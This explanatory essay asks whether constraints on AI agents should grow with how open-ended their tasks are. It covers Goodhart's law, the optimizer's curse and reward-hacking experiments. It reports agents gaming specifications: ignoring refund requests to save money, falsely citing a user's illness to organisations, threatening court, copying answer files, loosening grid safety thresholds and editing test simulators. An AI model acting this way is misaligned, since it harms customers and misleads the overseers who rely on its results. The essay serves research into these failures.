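# Scaling constraints with the open-endedness of an AI agent's task

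## What makes a task open-ended and what can be constrained

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a payment system, observes the result and chooses its next action. Businesses and researchers use language models for work that ranges from filling in one step of a written procedure to pursuing a goal for weeks by whatever route the model finds. A task is open-ended to the extent that it leaves the agent to decide the steps, the tools, the subgoals and what counts as done.

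People who deploy agents limit them by withholding tools, capping spending, fixing the order of the work or requiring approval for certain actions. Constraint strength is how much such a limit reduces what the agent can do or how hard it can pursue its goal. Whether constraint strength should rise with open-endedness matters to AI safety researchers and to anyone who configures an agent.

### Three ways to handle a refund

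Suppose an online shop wants help with customers who ask for their money back. It could set up a language model in any of these ways:

1. A refund workflow. The model classifies an incoming message. Ordinary code then looks up the order and pays the refund if the order is under 30 days old.
2. A complaints agent. The model has tools for reading orders, writing to customers and paying refunds, and its instruction is to resolve the complaint.
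3. A cost-cutting agent. The model has access to the shop's systems, and its instruction is to lower refund costs this quarter.

The worst the model can do in the refund workflow is misread a message. The complaints agent can do much more harm, such as promising things the shop never offers. The cost-cutting agent must first decide what to work on. It could lower refund costs by tracing returns to one badly packed product or catching fraudulent claims, but also by hiding the refund form three menus deep, demanding pointless documents or leaving emails unanswered.

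That last behaviour has already appeared in simulated shops. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which a model receives $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Claude Opus 5.5 refused customers' refund requests, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in an earlier round, where models ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in total across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655 and still won. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

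The three refund systems differ in several respects at once, and it helps to pull these apart.

| | Refund workflow | Complaints agent | Cost-cutting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the steps | The programmer | The agent, within one case | The agent, including which problems to tackle |
| Available actions | One classification | Any message, any refund | Anything the shop's systems allow |
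| Duration | Seconds | Hours or days | Three months |
| Precision of the goal | Exact rule | Vague ("resolve") | Exact number, everything else unstated |
| Checking success | Compare with the order record | Ask the customer, perhaps | Easy for the number, hard for the shop's real interest |

The number of tools is a poor measure of the actions available to an agent, because a single email tool can send any message to anyone. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) shows how widely such a tool can be used. Six assistants had to recover a £350 train fare for a customer after the 28-day deadline for claims had passed. They had access to the real web and to email, though the testers intercepted the messages and simulated the replies. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member of parliament. Fable 5.1 told five organisations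 about the illness of the user's mother and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. Three of the assistants threatened court proceedings.

That task had a precise goal, and success was easy to test by checking whether the money arrived. Only the steps and actions were open-ended, but that was enough to allow strategies the user would be unlikely to approve.

The cost-cutting agent's goal is less precise than it looks, because its instruction specifies one number but not what the shop would refuse to sacrifice to improve it. An accountant can verify the number in an afternoon, but the loss of customers who felt cheated may take a year to show.

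### Workflows and agents

The refund workflow differs from the other two systems in the way that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguished workflows from agents in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024). Workflows run language models and tools through code paths that a programmer wrote in advance, while in agents the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The definition was welcome partly because people had come to use the word "agent" so loosely. In a note also titled *Building effective agents*, the software developer Simon Willison complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition.

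Anthropic uses refunds as an example for both workflows and agents. One workflow pattern, routing, sorts customer messages into general questions, refund requests and technical support, and sends each to its own procedure. Customer support is also a leading example of work that suits agents, because a conversation can turn in many directions and software can issue a refund directly. How open-ended a task is therefore depends very little on its subject matter and much more on how much of the task the business hands over to the AI.

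Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or hardcode a path, and adds that the developer "must have some level of trust" in the model's decisions. It warns of higher costs and of errors that compound over many turns. It advises testing agents in isolated environments with guardrails, and says that stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of iterations, are a common way to keep control.

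The line between workflows and agents is not sharp in practice. Anthropic describes workflows as following predefined paths, but it includes a pattern in which a central model chooses the subtasks and delegates them to other models. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* also notes that many real systems mix scripted steps with steps the model chooses. Open-endedness comes in degrees, so a two-way division is too coarse for deciding how strong a constraint should be.

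### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers a finer scheme that grades agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy is the agent's causal impact on its environment, which depends on how much control the agent has and whether the environment is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. Goal complexity is how far the agent can break down and balance its goals. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. The "principal" in the table is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

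| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes only | No goal | No task |
| 1 | One automated task, the rest under direct oversight | Constrained impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Intermediate impact in a simulation, or constrained impact through people | One goal, longer sequence of actions | Closely related tasks |
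| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical points | Comprehensive impact in a simulation, intermediate through people, or constrained in the physical world | Subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several different domains |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Comprehensive impact through people, or intermediate in the physical world | Many subgoals to balance and sequence | Most human cognitive domains |
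| 5 | All tasks, without oversight or control | Comprehensive impact in the physical world | Sets its own goals and interprets underspecified ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Each dimension has a different use in governance. Efficacy indicates the level of risk. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to verify that the agent is doing what people want. A person can compare a summary with a reference summary, but has no such reference for a long plan full of trade-offs. Generality affects whether rules should cover one domain or many. On autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the strength of oversight "should directly correspond to the agent's level of independence", which is close to the idea of scaling constraints with open-endedness. An agent that only executes a predefined workflow may need very little oversight.

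However, their scales grade agents, while open-endedness is a property of tasks. A model that can handle many subgoals may be used in the refund workflow only to sort messages. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly allow for this by noting that the profile of one underlying model can vary greatly with its tools and surroundings.

Autonomy corresponds to who chooses the steps, and the top of the goal-complexity scale corresponds to vagueness in the goal. The other correspondences are weaker. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count "achieve X without letting Y happen" as a more complex goal than X alone. But if the shop tells its cost-cutting agent to lower refund costs without refusing any valid claim, the added condition leaves the agent fewer options, so the task becomes less open-ended even though the goal is more complex. The efficacy scale also has no obvious place for an agent that pays refunds through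 software, which moves real money without a human intermediary or a physical object.

### Difficulty and stakes are separate matters

An open-ended task is not necessarily a hard one, or one where a mistake would be serious, though people often use the term to mean either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes between these properties. It lists complexity (inherent difficulty), criticality (severity of failure), duration, verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity as separate task characteristics, and treats the autonomy granted to the agent as a further axis.

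AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, faced a very difficult task with hardly any stakes. The possible games outnumber the atoms in the universe, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo the lowest non-zero grades for efficacy and generality because it can't affect anything beyond the board. Its task is open-ended only in that it chooses its own moves. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal, when the game ends and who has won.

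A task can have high stakes without being open-ended. A script that deletes old customer records every night does an easy job with nothing to decide, but a wrong date in the script could permanently destroy data. Tomašev and colleagues give deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task, and call for stricter safeguards around irreversible tasks than around reversible ones. A self-driving Waymo car is a less clear example. Its domain is narrow and its errors can kill, but it also has to make many decisions from second to second, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it 4 out of 5 on autonomy and goal complexity.

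An open-ended task can be easy and harmless. Tomašev and colleagues use "Design a compelling logo" to illustrate subjectivity. The agent chooses the style, the colours, the number of drafts and when to stop. If the drafts go into a folder for someone to look at, a bad one wastes a minute of that person's time.

Real assignments tend to combine these properties. The cost-cutting agent's task, for example, is open-ended, fairly hard and connected to live payments. This makes measured exploit rates (the share of runs in which an agent games its specification) difficult to interpret, because longer and freer tasks are usually harder too.

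### Proxies, Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Refund costs are a proxy: a measurable target that the agent pursues in place of what people want. The shop wants to be profitable and to keep its customers, and it picked refund costs because it can count them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) puts the relation in its simplest form as

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the real goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For the shop, ξ is small when costs fall because the packing improved. It is large when costs fall because customers gave up.

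Goodhart's law is the observation that such measures tend to fail when people target them. Its familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law from a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin, to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it. Goodhart's 1975 version was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

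*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which it classes as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional form needs only an imperfect correlation, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone. In the extremal form, optimization pushes a system out of the range in which the correlation held. For example, a five per cent fall in a company's annual refund bill may well mean better products, but a ninety-five per cent fall almost certainly means something else, and nothing in the previous year's data would indicate this.

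Exploiting such a gap is called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, which is harder, the robot flipped it over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the blue block. Such requirements are easy to omit, and Krakovna and colleagues expect more omissions as tasks grow too complex for a designer to consider every detail.

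An unexpected solution can also be welcome. AlphaGo's Move 37 astonished expert players and proved pivotal in its game against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place the move on the same spectrum as the flipped block, and concede that there is no objective way to tell welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. A constraint that rules out surprising solutions therefore rules out good ones as well.

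Many papers call specification gaming "reward hacking", a term that now has two meanings. The older one concerns training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards whatever earns a high reward, and if the reward function is faulty, the model learns habits its developers didn't want. For example, a model may learn to flatter people because flattered people give higher ratings, even though it hasn't cheated on any task a user set. In the newer sense, a finished model cheats on a task in its instructions, for instance by altering the tests meant to check its code. The model doesn't need to receive a reward at the time. The shop's cost-cutting agent could hide the refund form even though it would get no reward for a lower refund bill.

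The two often go together, because a model that is rewarded for cheating in training may keep cheating afterwards. But cheating can have other causes. For example, a model may have learned persistence from sound training and take it too far when a task turns out to be impossible. Fixing the reward function would not address that cause. "Specification gaming" is the safer term when nobody has established how the behaviour arose.

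### Where a constraint can act

A constraint can limit how hard the agent pursues its goal. The shop might ask for a five per cent cut in refund costs and tell the agent to stop there, which removes most of the reward for extreme measures. A constraint can also limit the agent's actions. For example, the agent could have read-only access to the website, so that it cannot hide the form. It can set the sequence of steps, for example through software that keeps a claim open until the agent has looked up the order and answered the customer. Or it can require human review, with a manager approving every change of policy before it takes effect.

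These limits fail in different ways. Read-only access doesn't prevent emails from going unanswered, and a manager who approves forty changes a day may stop reading them.

A constraint reduces how much the agent decides. If the shop adds enough rules about the order of steps, for example, its complaints agent becomes a refund workflow. Open-endedness therefore has to describe the task as the principal first states it, before anyone adds limits, or tightly constrained tasks would never count as open-ended. Let o be the open-endedness of the task as first stated, s its stakes, and t the degree of trust that the agent's record supports. Let c\*(o, s, t) be the best constraint strength, the point beyond which further tightening loses more in useful work than it prevents in harm. The thesis is that c\* rises with o when s and t are fixed.

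Part of this is trivially true, because the refund workflow leaves the model so little freedom that an added limit has almost nothing to remove. The disagreement is about tasks that leave the model substantial freedom, and whether the cost-cutting agent should lose a larger share of that freedom than the complaints agent when the stakes and the model are the same.

It would count against the thesis if experiments showed that, at the same level of difficulty, agents game their specifications no more often when they have more freedom. It would also count against the thesis if stakes explained all the variation worth acting on. The nightly deletion script needs firmer safeguards than the logo designer, although it is far less open-ended. If open-endedness does not improve predictions of harm among tasks with equal stakes, it should not determine how tightly an agent is constrained.

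Trust might matter more than either. In the vending simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had the same goal and the same freedom, but one paid its customers more than seventy times as much as the other. This is consistent with the thesis, since t differs between the two models, but it suggests that choosing the right model can achieve more than tightening the limits on the wrong one.

Finally, constraints might hurt performance most on the tasks that, according to the thesis, need the most of them. Anthropic recommends agents for problems whose solution path nobody can write down in advance. If strong constraints mainly stop the agent from finding that path, c\* could fall as o rises, and it would make sense to watch an unconstrained agent closely or not use an agent at all.

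## How a larger choice of strategies magnifies errors in the goal

An agent with a more open-ended task has more strategies to choose from. If it picks the one that scores best on a proxy for the intended goal, it will tend to pick one that the proxy overrates, and the overestimate grows with the number of strategies it compares. This is the main theoretical reason to expect open-endedness to make a flawed goal more harmful, but whether a larger overestimate leads to a worse outcome depends on the kind of error in the proxy.

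### The best of n strategies

Suppose the shop's cost-cutting agent thinks of n strategies and scores each one by M = G + ξ, where G is the strategy's true value to the shop and ξ is an error. Let G and ξ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent carries out the strategy with the highest M.

The scores then have a variance of 2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54 on average, so the average winning score is about √2 × 1.54 = 2.18. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. The shop can expect a true value of about 1.09, which the proxy overestimates by the same amount. With 1,000 strategies, the average winning score rises to about 4.58, and the true value and the overestimate are each about 2.29.

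Both the overestimate and the true value have more than doubled. The shop is better off with the agent that considered 1,000 strategies, even though that agent's forecast was further from the truth. If all errors were like this, there would be no reason to limit the agent's choice. Removing strategies at random would reduce the overestimate but also make the result worse.

Smith and Winkler named this upward bias the optimizer's curse in 2006, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) recounts. The remedy is to expect less than the score, which in this example means halving every score. This correction leaves the ranking unchanged if every strategy has the same error variance, but can change it if the variances differ. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 corresponds to an expected true value of 1.5, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 4 corresponds to only 0.8. Unfamiliar strategies probably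 have larger error variances, so an agent that ranks by raw score will be biased towards them.

The same pattern holds for noisier proxies. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) notes that the gain in the proxy grows roughly as √(2 ln n), while the genuine share of that gain stays fixed at ρ², the squared correlation between proxy and true value. A fixed share of a growing gain also grows, so the paper's formula contradicts its conclusion that "stronger optimization does not help". If the error variance is 4, only a fifth of the gain is genuine, yet going from ten strategies to 1,000 still raises the expected true value from 0.69 to 1.45.

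*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends the calculation to errors that depend on the true value. If a is the variance of G, b the variance of ξ and c their covariance, the expected true value at a very high score m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This can be negative only if a + c is negative, which means the proxy and the true value were negatively correlated from the start. The shop could discover that from last year's records. So when the quantities are normally distributed, a proxy that works for ordinary strategies also works for extreme ones.

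### Rare but very large errors

Real loopholes can produce very large errors, which normal distributions make almost impossible. Suppose one strategy in 1,000 is a loophole, such as hiding the refund form, with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −5. The other strategies are as before. The table shows what the shop can expect from the winning strategy.

| Strategies compared | Proxy score, no loopholes | True value, no loopholes | True value, one loophole per 1,000 strategies |
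|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −2.32 |

With ten strategies, the agent has a 1% chance of finding a loophole. With 1,000, the chance rises to 63%, and the agent will choose a loophole whenever it finds one, because strategies that don't use a loophole rarely score above 6. The expected true value peaks when the agent compares about 45 strategies, and comparing more than that makes the shop worse off.

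The general theory deals with heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because just one of them is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the expected true value of strategies that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected true value returns to the average for all strategies, so the agent does no better than one that picks at random. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without limit.

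Independence matters as much as the tails do. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value has variance 1, and the error has variance 4 for strategies with a true value between −1 and 1 but is zero for all others. The proxy is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed, yet very high scores come almost entirely from the mediocre strategies with noisy scores. (Kwa and colleagues put the limiting true value at 0. It is actually 1, because the highest scores among those strategies come from the ones nearest the upper edge, but the gains still stop.)

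Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, which are models trained to score text as human raters would. The scores looked light-tailed, for example across 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model. However, Gao and colleagues had already found in 2023 that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true quality, which can't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality, because text that gets an undeservedly high score may also have features that people dislike.

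### Is harm the default?

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* sorts the possible outcomes into four kinds, according to what happens among the strategies that score above a threshold as that threshold rises.

| Kind of Goodhart's law | Correlation between proxy and true value | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
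| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The normal example is benign, and independent heavy-tailed errors produce the weak kind. The paper demonstrates the strong kind with a constructed case in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where true value is smallest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, which introduced the weak and strong kinds, uses "strong" more broadly for any case in which over-optimizing the measure harms the goal.

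The definitions describe a limit that an agent may never reach. The loophole example counts as benign under them because an agent that compared well over a trillion strategies would find an honest one scoring above 10. But if the agent compares anywhere from about 350 to hundreds of billions of strategies, the expected true value is negative.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. Nobody can specify human preferences completely, so any proxy for them contains some error. They argue that strong Goodhart is avoidable only if this error has a thinner tail than true value, and that this is unlikely because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained. Since nobody can tell in advance where optimization turns harmful, they conclude that developers need a principled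 limit on it, such as stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

The claim about tails is too strong. In the normal example, the error's tail is as thick as true value's, and more optimization still helps. If the error has a thicker tail but remains independent of true value, the result is the weak kind, which wastes effort but leaves the shop no worse off than a random choice would. The strong kind also requires large errors to coincide with low true value. The number of unconstrained dimensions does not make a tail thick, since the sum of many small independent errors is close to normally distributed. A single dimension along which the error can be very large would be enough, but Maier and colleagues do not show that there is one.

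Their point about the unknown turning point still holds and is a reason for caution. However, the optimization they discuss is mainly the training of the model. A limit on training would affect the model that sorts refund emails as much as the one that runs the shop, so the argument gives no reason to treat open-ended tasks differently.

### When the proxy omits something the agent can trade away

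A better reason to expect large errors to coincide with low true value is that improving a proxy usually uses up resources such as money, staff time or customers' patience. If the proxy leaves one of these out, the agent can use it up without penalty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a world with limited resources and several attributes that people value, only some of which the proxy includes. They proved that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so the optimization would not have finished.

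Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, x and y. True value is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. Resources limit the world to states where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. In the shop's case, x can stand for savings on refunds and y for customers' goodwill, with both starting at 3. This starting point leaves some resources unused, so the agent can raise x to about 3.58 without changing y, for example through better packing. True value rises from 6 to 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. Any further savings reduce goodwill, and the agent ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true value of 4.25.

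An agent with no means of reducing goodwill would have stopped at 6.58. This is the clearest theoretical argument for restricting an open-ended agent. The harm comes from options that sacrifice something the proxy omits to gain something it measures, and an agent has more of these options when it can access more of the shop's systems.

The harm is not inevitable, though. If the shop starts at x = y = 2, the agent finishes at the same point but raises true value from 4 to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy becomes arbitrarily harmful, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth objects that a floor, or lower limit, on that attribute may stop the fall before any harm occurs, as it does for the shop that starts at 2. The condition also excludes every case in which the possible harm is limited, although trade-offs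 can clearly do damage in those cases too. Floors are useful in practice because people can create them. For example, read-only access to the website prevents the agent from making the refund form less visible, without anyone having to work out how much visibility is worth.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a proxy safe for an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent for an electricity grid has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then edits the simulator that tests its code. An incompetent agent could not have done this, and in their model random or simple behaviour is safe. Their main result is a lower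 bound:

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D

The left side is the number of bits the proxy contains about what the designer wants. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer among all outcomes. The quantity p is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. In a varied environment p is tiny, because most outcomes are out of reach and the designer can't know in advance which ones. The designer then has to identify an enormous number of acceptable alternatives.

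This ties the harm from a flawed goal directly to the complexity of the setting. But the theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Language models generalize much better than that. If the shop tells its agent not to hide the refund form, the agent can infer that burying it under pointless paperwork is also wrong. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of similar outcomes, but they assume the agent generalizes perfectly within a cluster and not at all between clusters. They also prove that a suitably limited agent can do better than either an uninformed agent or an unlimited one, which they call Goldilocks' law. This result supports methods such as quantilizers, which choose at random among fairly high-scoring actions.

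### Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's experiments

Theory can show that a proxy is open to gaming, but this is "far from a guarantee of hacking" (*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, 2022). *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic test of whether hacking happens in practice. Before language-model agents were common, Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks in simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic and blood glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each network on one of nine flawed proxies, then measured how well it did on the true objective.

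"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" defines optimization power as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to", and varies it through model size, length of training, precision of actions and quality of observations. This definition combines an agent's ability, which increases with the size of its network, and its freedom, which increases with the range of actions it is permitted, although the two matter separately for constraints.

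The traffic experiment on action precision came closest to isolating the effect of the agent's freedom. The network controlled the acceleration of some of the cars, and Pan and colleagues rounded its outputs to coarser or finer steps while keeping the network's size fixed. With finer steps, performance on the true objective got worse while the proxy score stayed about the same. This result fits the idea that more options do more harm, but the mechanism doesn't match the best-of-n calculation, in which a larger choice should raise the proxy score. The experiment also tested only one kind of freedom in one environment.

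Pan and colleagues simulated cars merging onto a highway. The true objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their car by slightly slowing the traffic. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Cars already on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp, so average speed rose even though the stopped car never completed its trip. The behaviour of the smaller networks gave little sign that this would happen. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition, and they found one with four of the nine proxies.

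As the networks grew, five of the nine proxies led to worse true outcomes. Four of the nine included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm. The other five replaced a consideration, left one out or measured it in only part of the system, and four of these did harm. The theory of omitted attributes would predict roughly this pattern. The one harmless proxy in the second group, from Riverraid, rewarded the pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which also earned points in the real game.

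A proxy that seems harmless at first may still do harm later. In Riverraid, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no damage as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the agent's true reward eventually fell.

### When cheating is easier than honest work

All of these models leave out how much effort a strategy takes, which a rival account treats as the most important factor. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) proposes that agents game a task when an exploit is simpler, given how the agent searches, than the honest solution. One of the benchmark's tasks was to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, found a file that already contained the answers and copied them, all in two calls. The reduction in effort can be much larger on long projects. In *SWE-Marathon*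 (2026), a test of very long software tasks, attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task.

The two accounts agree that removing exploits helps, but they disagree about much else.

| Change to the task | If the size of the search matters | If relative effort matters |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work becomes harder, with the same freedom and the same exploits | Little change in gaming | More gaming |
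| A new tool makes honest work easier | Somewhat more gaming, because there are more strategies | Less gaming |
| A fixed procedure contains one very hard step with an easy shortcut | Little gaming | Frequent gaming at that step |
| An exploit becomes harder to find | Less gaming, until the search is long enough | Less gaming, and very little once honest work is easier |

The first row is the most informative because Thaman tested it. Thaman used harder versions of the tasks, which raised the typical honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23 without adding exploits, and exploit rates rose in all 13 models. This favours the effort account, though not decisively. If a harder task lowers the scores of honest strategies, a loophole that used to score below them may now score above them, even for an agent that ignores effort.

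The last row is harder to use as a test, because both accounts predict that models will cheat less when the solution is harder to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found this when it hid the solution to a word game in progressively more obscure places. Training experiments suggest that a long search can overcome the difficulty. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a model took longer to learn more complicated loopholes but eventually reached almost full reward with all of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that gaming began between training steps 68 and 478, depending on the exploit. It began sooner when the exploit tended to accompany good answers, because training then reinforced both together.

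The two accounts may therefore apply at different stages. During training, an agent tries a huge number of behaviours and can eventually find an obscure exploit. A trained agent working on a refund problem probably considers a handful of strategies and stops at the first that seems to work, so how easy each one is matters more than how many there are.

The difference affects which constraints the shop can safely add. If the size of the search is what matters, removing almost any tool makes the agent less likely to find a loophole. But if relative effort matters, removing the wrong tool can make the agent more likely to use one. For example, if the shop cut off the agent's access to its packing and delivery records to narrow the task, tracing returns to a badly packed product would become much harder, while ignoring customers' emails would be just as easy as before.

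## Measurements of specification gaming in longer, harder and freer tasks

Several experiments published in 2025 and 2026 found that language-model agents game their specifications more often when a task is longer or harder. The rates ranged from zero to more than half of all runs, depending on the model and the setting. It is much less clear whether open-endedness also raises the rate, because researchers have mostly varied length or difficulty, and some of the highest rates come from tasks that leave the agent almost nothing to decide.

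### Longer chains of steps

The Reward Hacking Benchmark contains four kinds of work: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up code and reconstructing missing records from fragments. Each kind has six steps. Thaman tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on single steps and on chains of up to seven steps, in which each step needs the output of the one before.

Models rarely gamed chains of one or two steps. The exploit rate rose moderately up to four steps, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Thaman attributes the jump to the agent no longer being able to check whether its work will pass. It can verify its results in the first four steps, for example by counting records, but the grader judges the fifth by a standard the agent can't see, such as accuracy on hidden data.

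Cheating would be more common in longer chains even if the agent's chance of cheating at each step stayed the same. An agent with a 2% chance at each step will cheat somewhere in 4% of two-step chains and 13% of seven-step chains. A constant chance per step would produce a smooth rise, so the jump and plateau in Thaman's results suggest that something changes at the fifth step.

However, the evidence for this pattern is thin. Thaman ran five chains per model, or 65 at each length, so an average of 8.1% amounts to about five chains. Chains of much simpler tasks, such as validating dates, showed a similar trend at lower rates, with 2.3% at five steps. Those tasks have no obvious hidden standard at the fifth step, so length itself may have an effect.

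The benchmark fixes the order of the steps and what each one must produce, and the agent decides only how to carry them out, so a longer chain is not a more open-ended task. A seven-step chain is more like a long version of the shop's refund workflow than like its cost-cutting agent.

Longer work also gives an agent more time to discover an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested this with text games inside a simulated file system, where the experimenters planted exploits such as a file containing the solution. Three models from 2025 and early 2026 each played 20 series of ten Wordle games, with memory of the earlier games in the series. They often needed several games to find the solution file, but after using it once, a model almost always used it again.

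The paper calls this behaviour "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the agent now knows where the file is. Either way, an agent that runs the shop for three months has far more chances to find and reuse a shortcut than one that handles a single complaint.

Evaluations by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, suggest that cheating can be common on long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. When METR discarded those attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, because every usable run on them had involved attempted cheating.

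GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run on the same agent software. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect the rate, so its figures depend on both the model and the test.

### Larger programs with thinner checking

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write 30 programs, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, each of which covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features in ways the specification required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the results, while a hidden test would do both in a single query. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

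Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of program size, but the gap grew with size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, or about 50 points between the parser and the kernel. Size was still a poor predictor of the gap in any single run, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

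The larger programs also had fewer visible tests relative to their length. The last column of this table divides the average number of lines by the average number of visible tests.

| Size of reference program | Programs | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
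| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

A visible test in the largest group had to cover nearly nine times as much code as one in the smallest. The gap might therefore have grown because the tests covered less of the program, not because the agent had more freedom. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other programs.

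A gap may also reflect a lack of skill. In one run, the agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it had built each feature separately and the parts could not share information. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. They also found smaller gaps in stronger models, as one would expect if most of the gap came from a lack of skill. In Thaman's benchmark, by contrast, OpenAI's o3 had both the second-highest success rate and the second-highest exploit rate.

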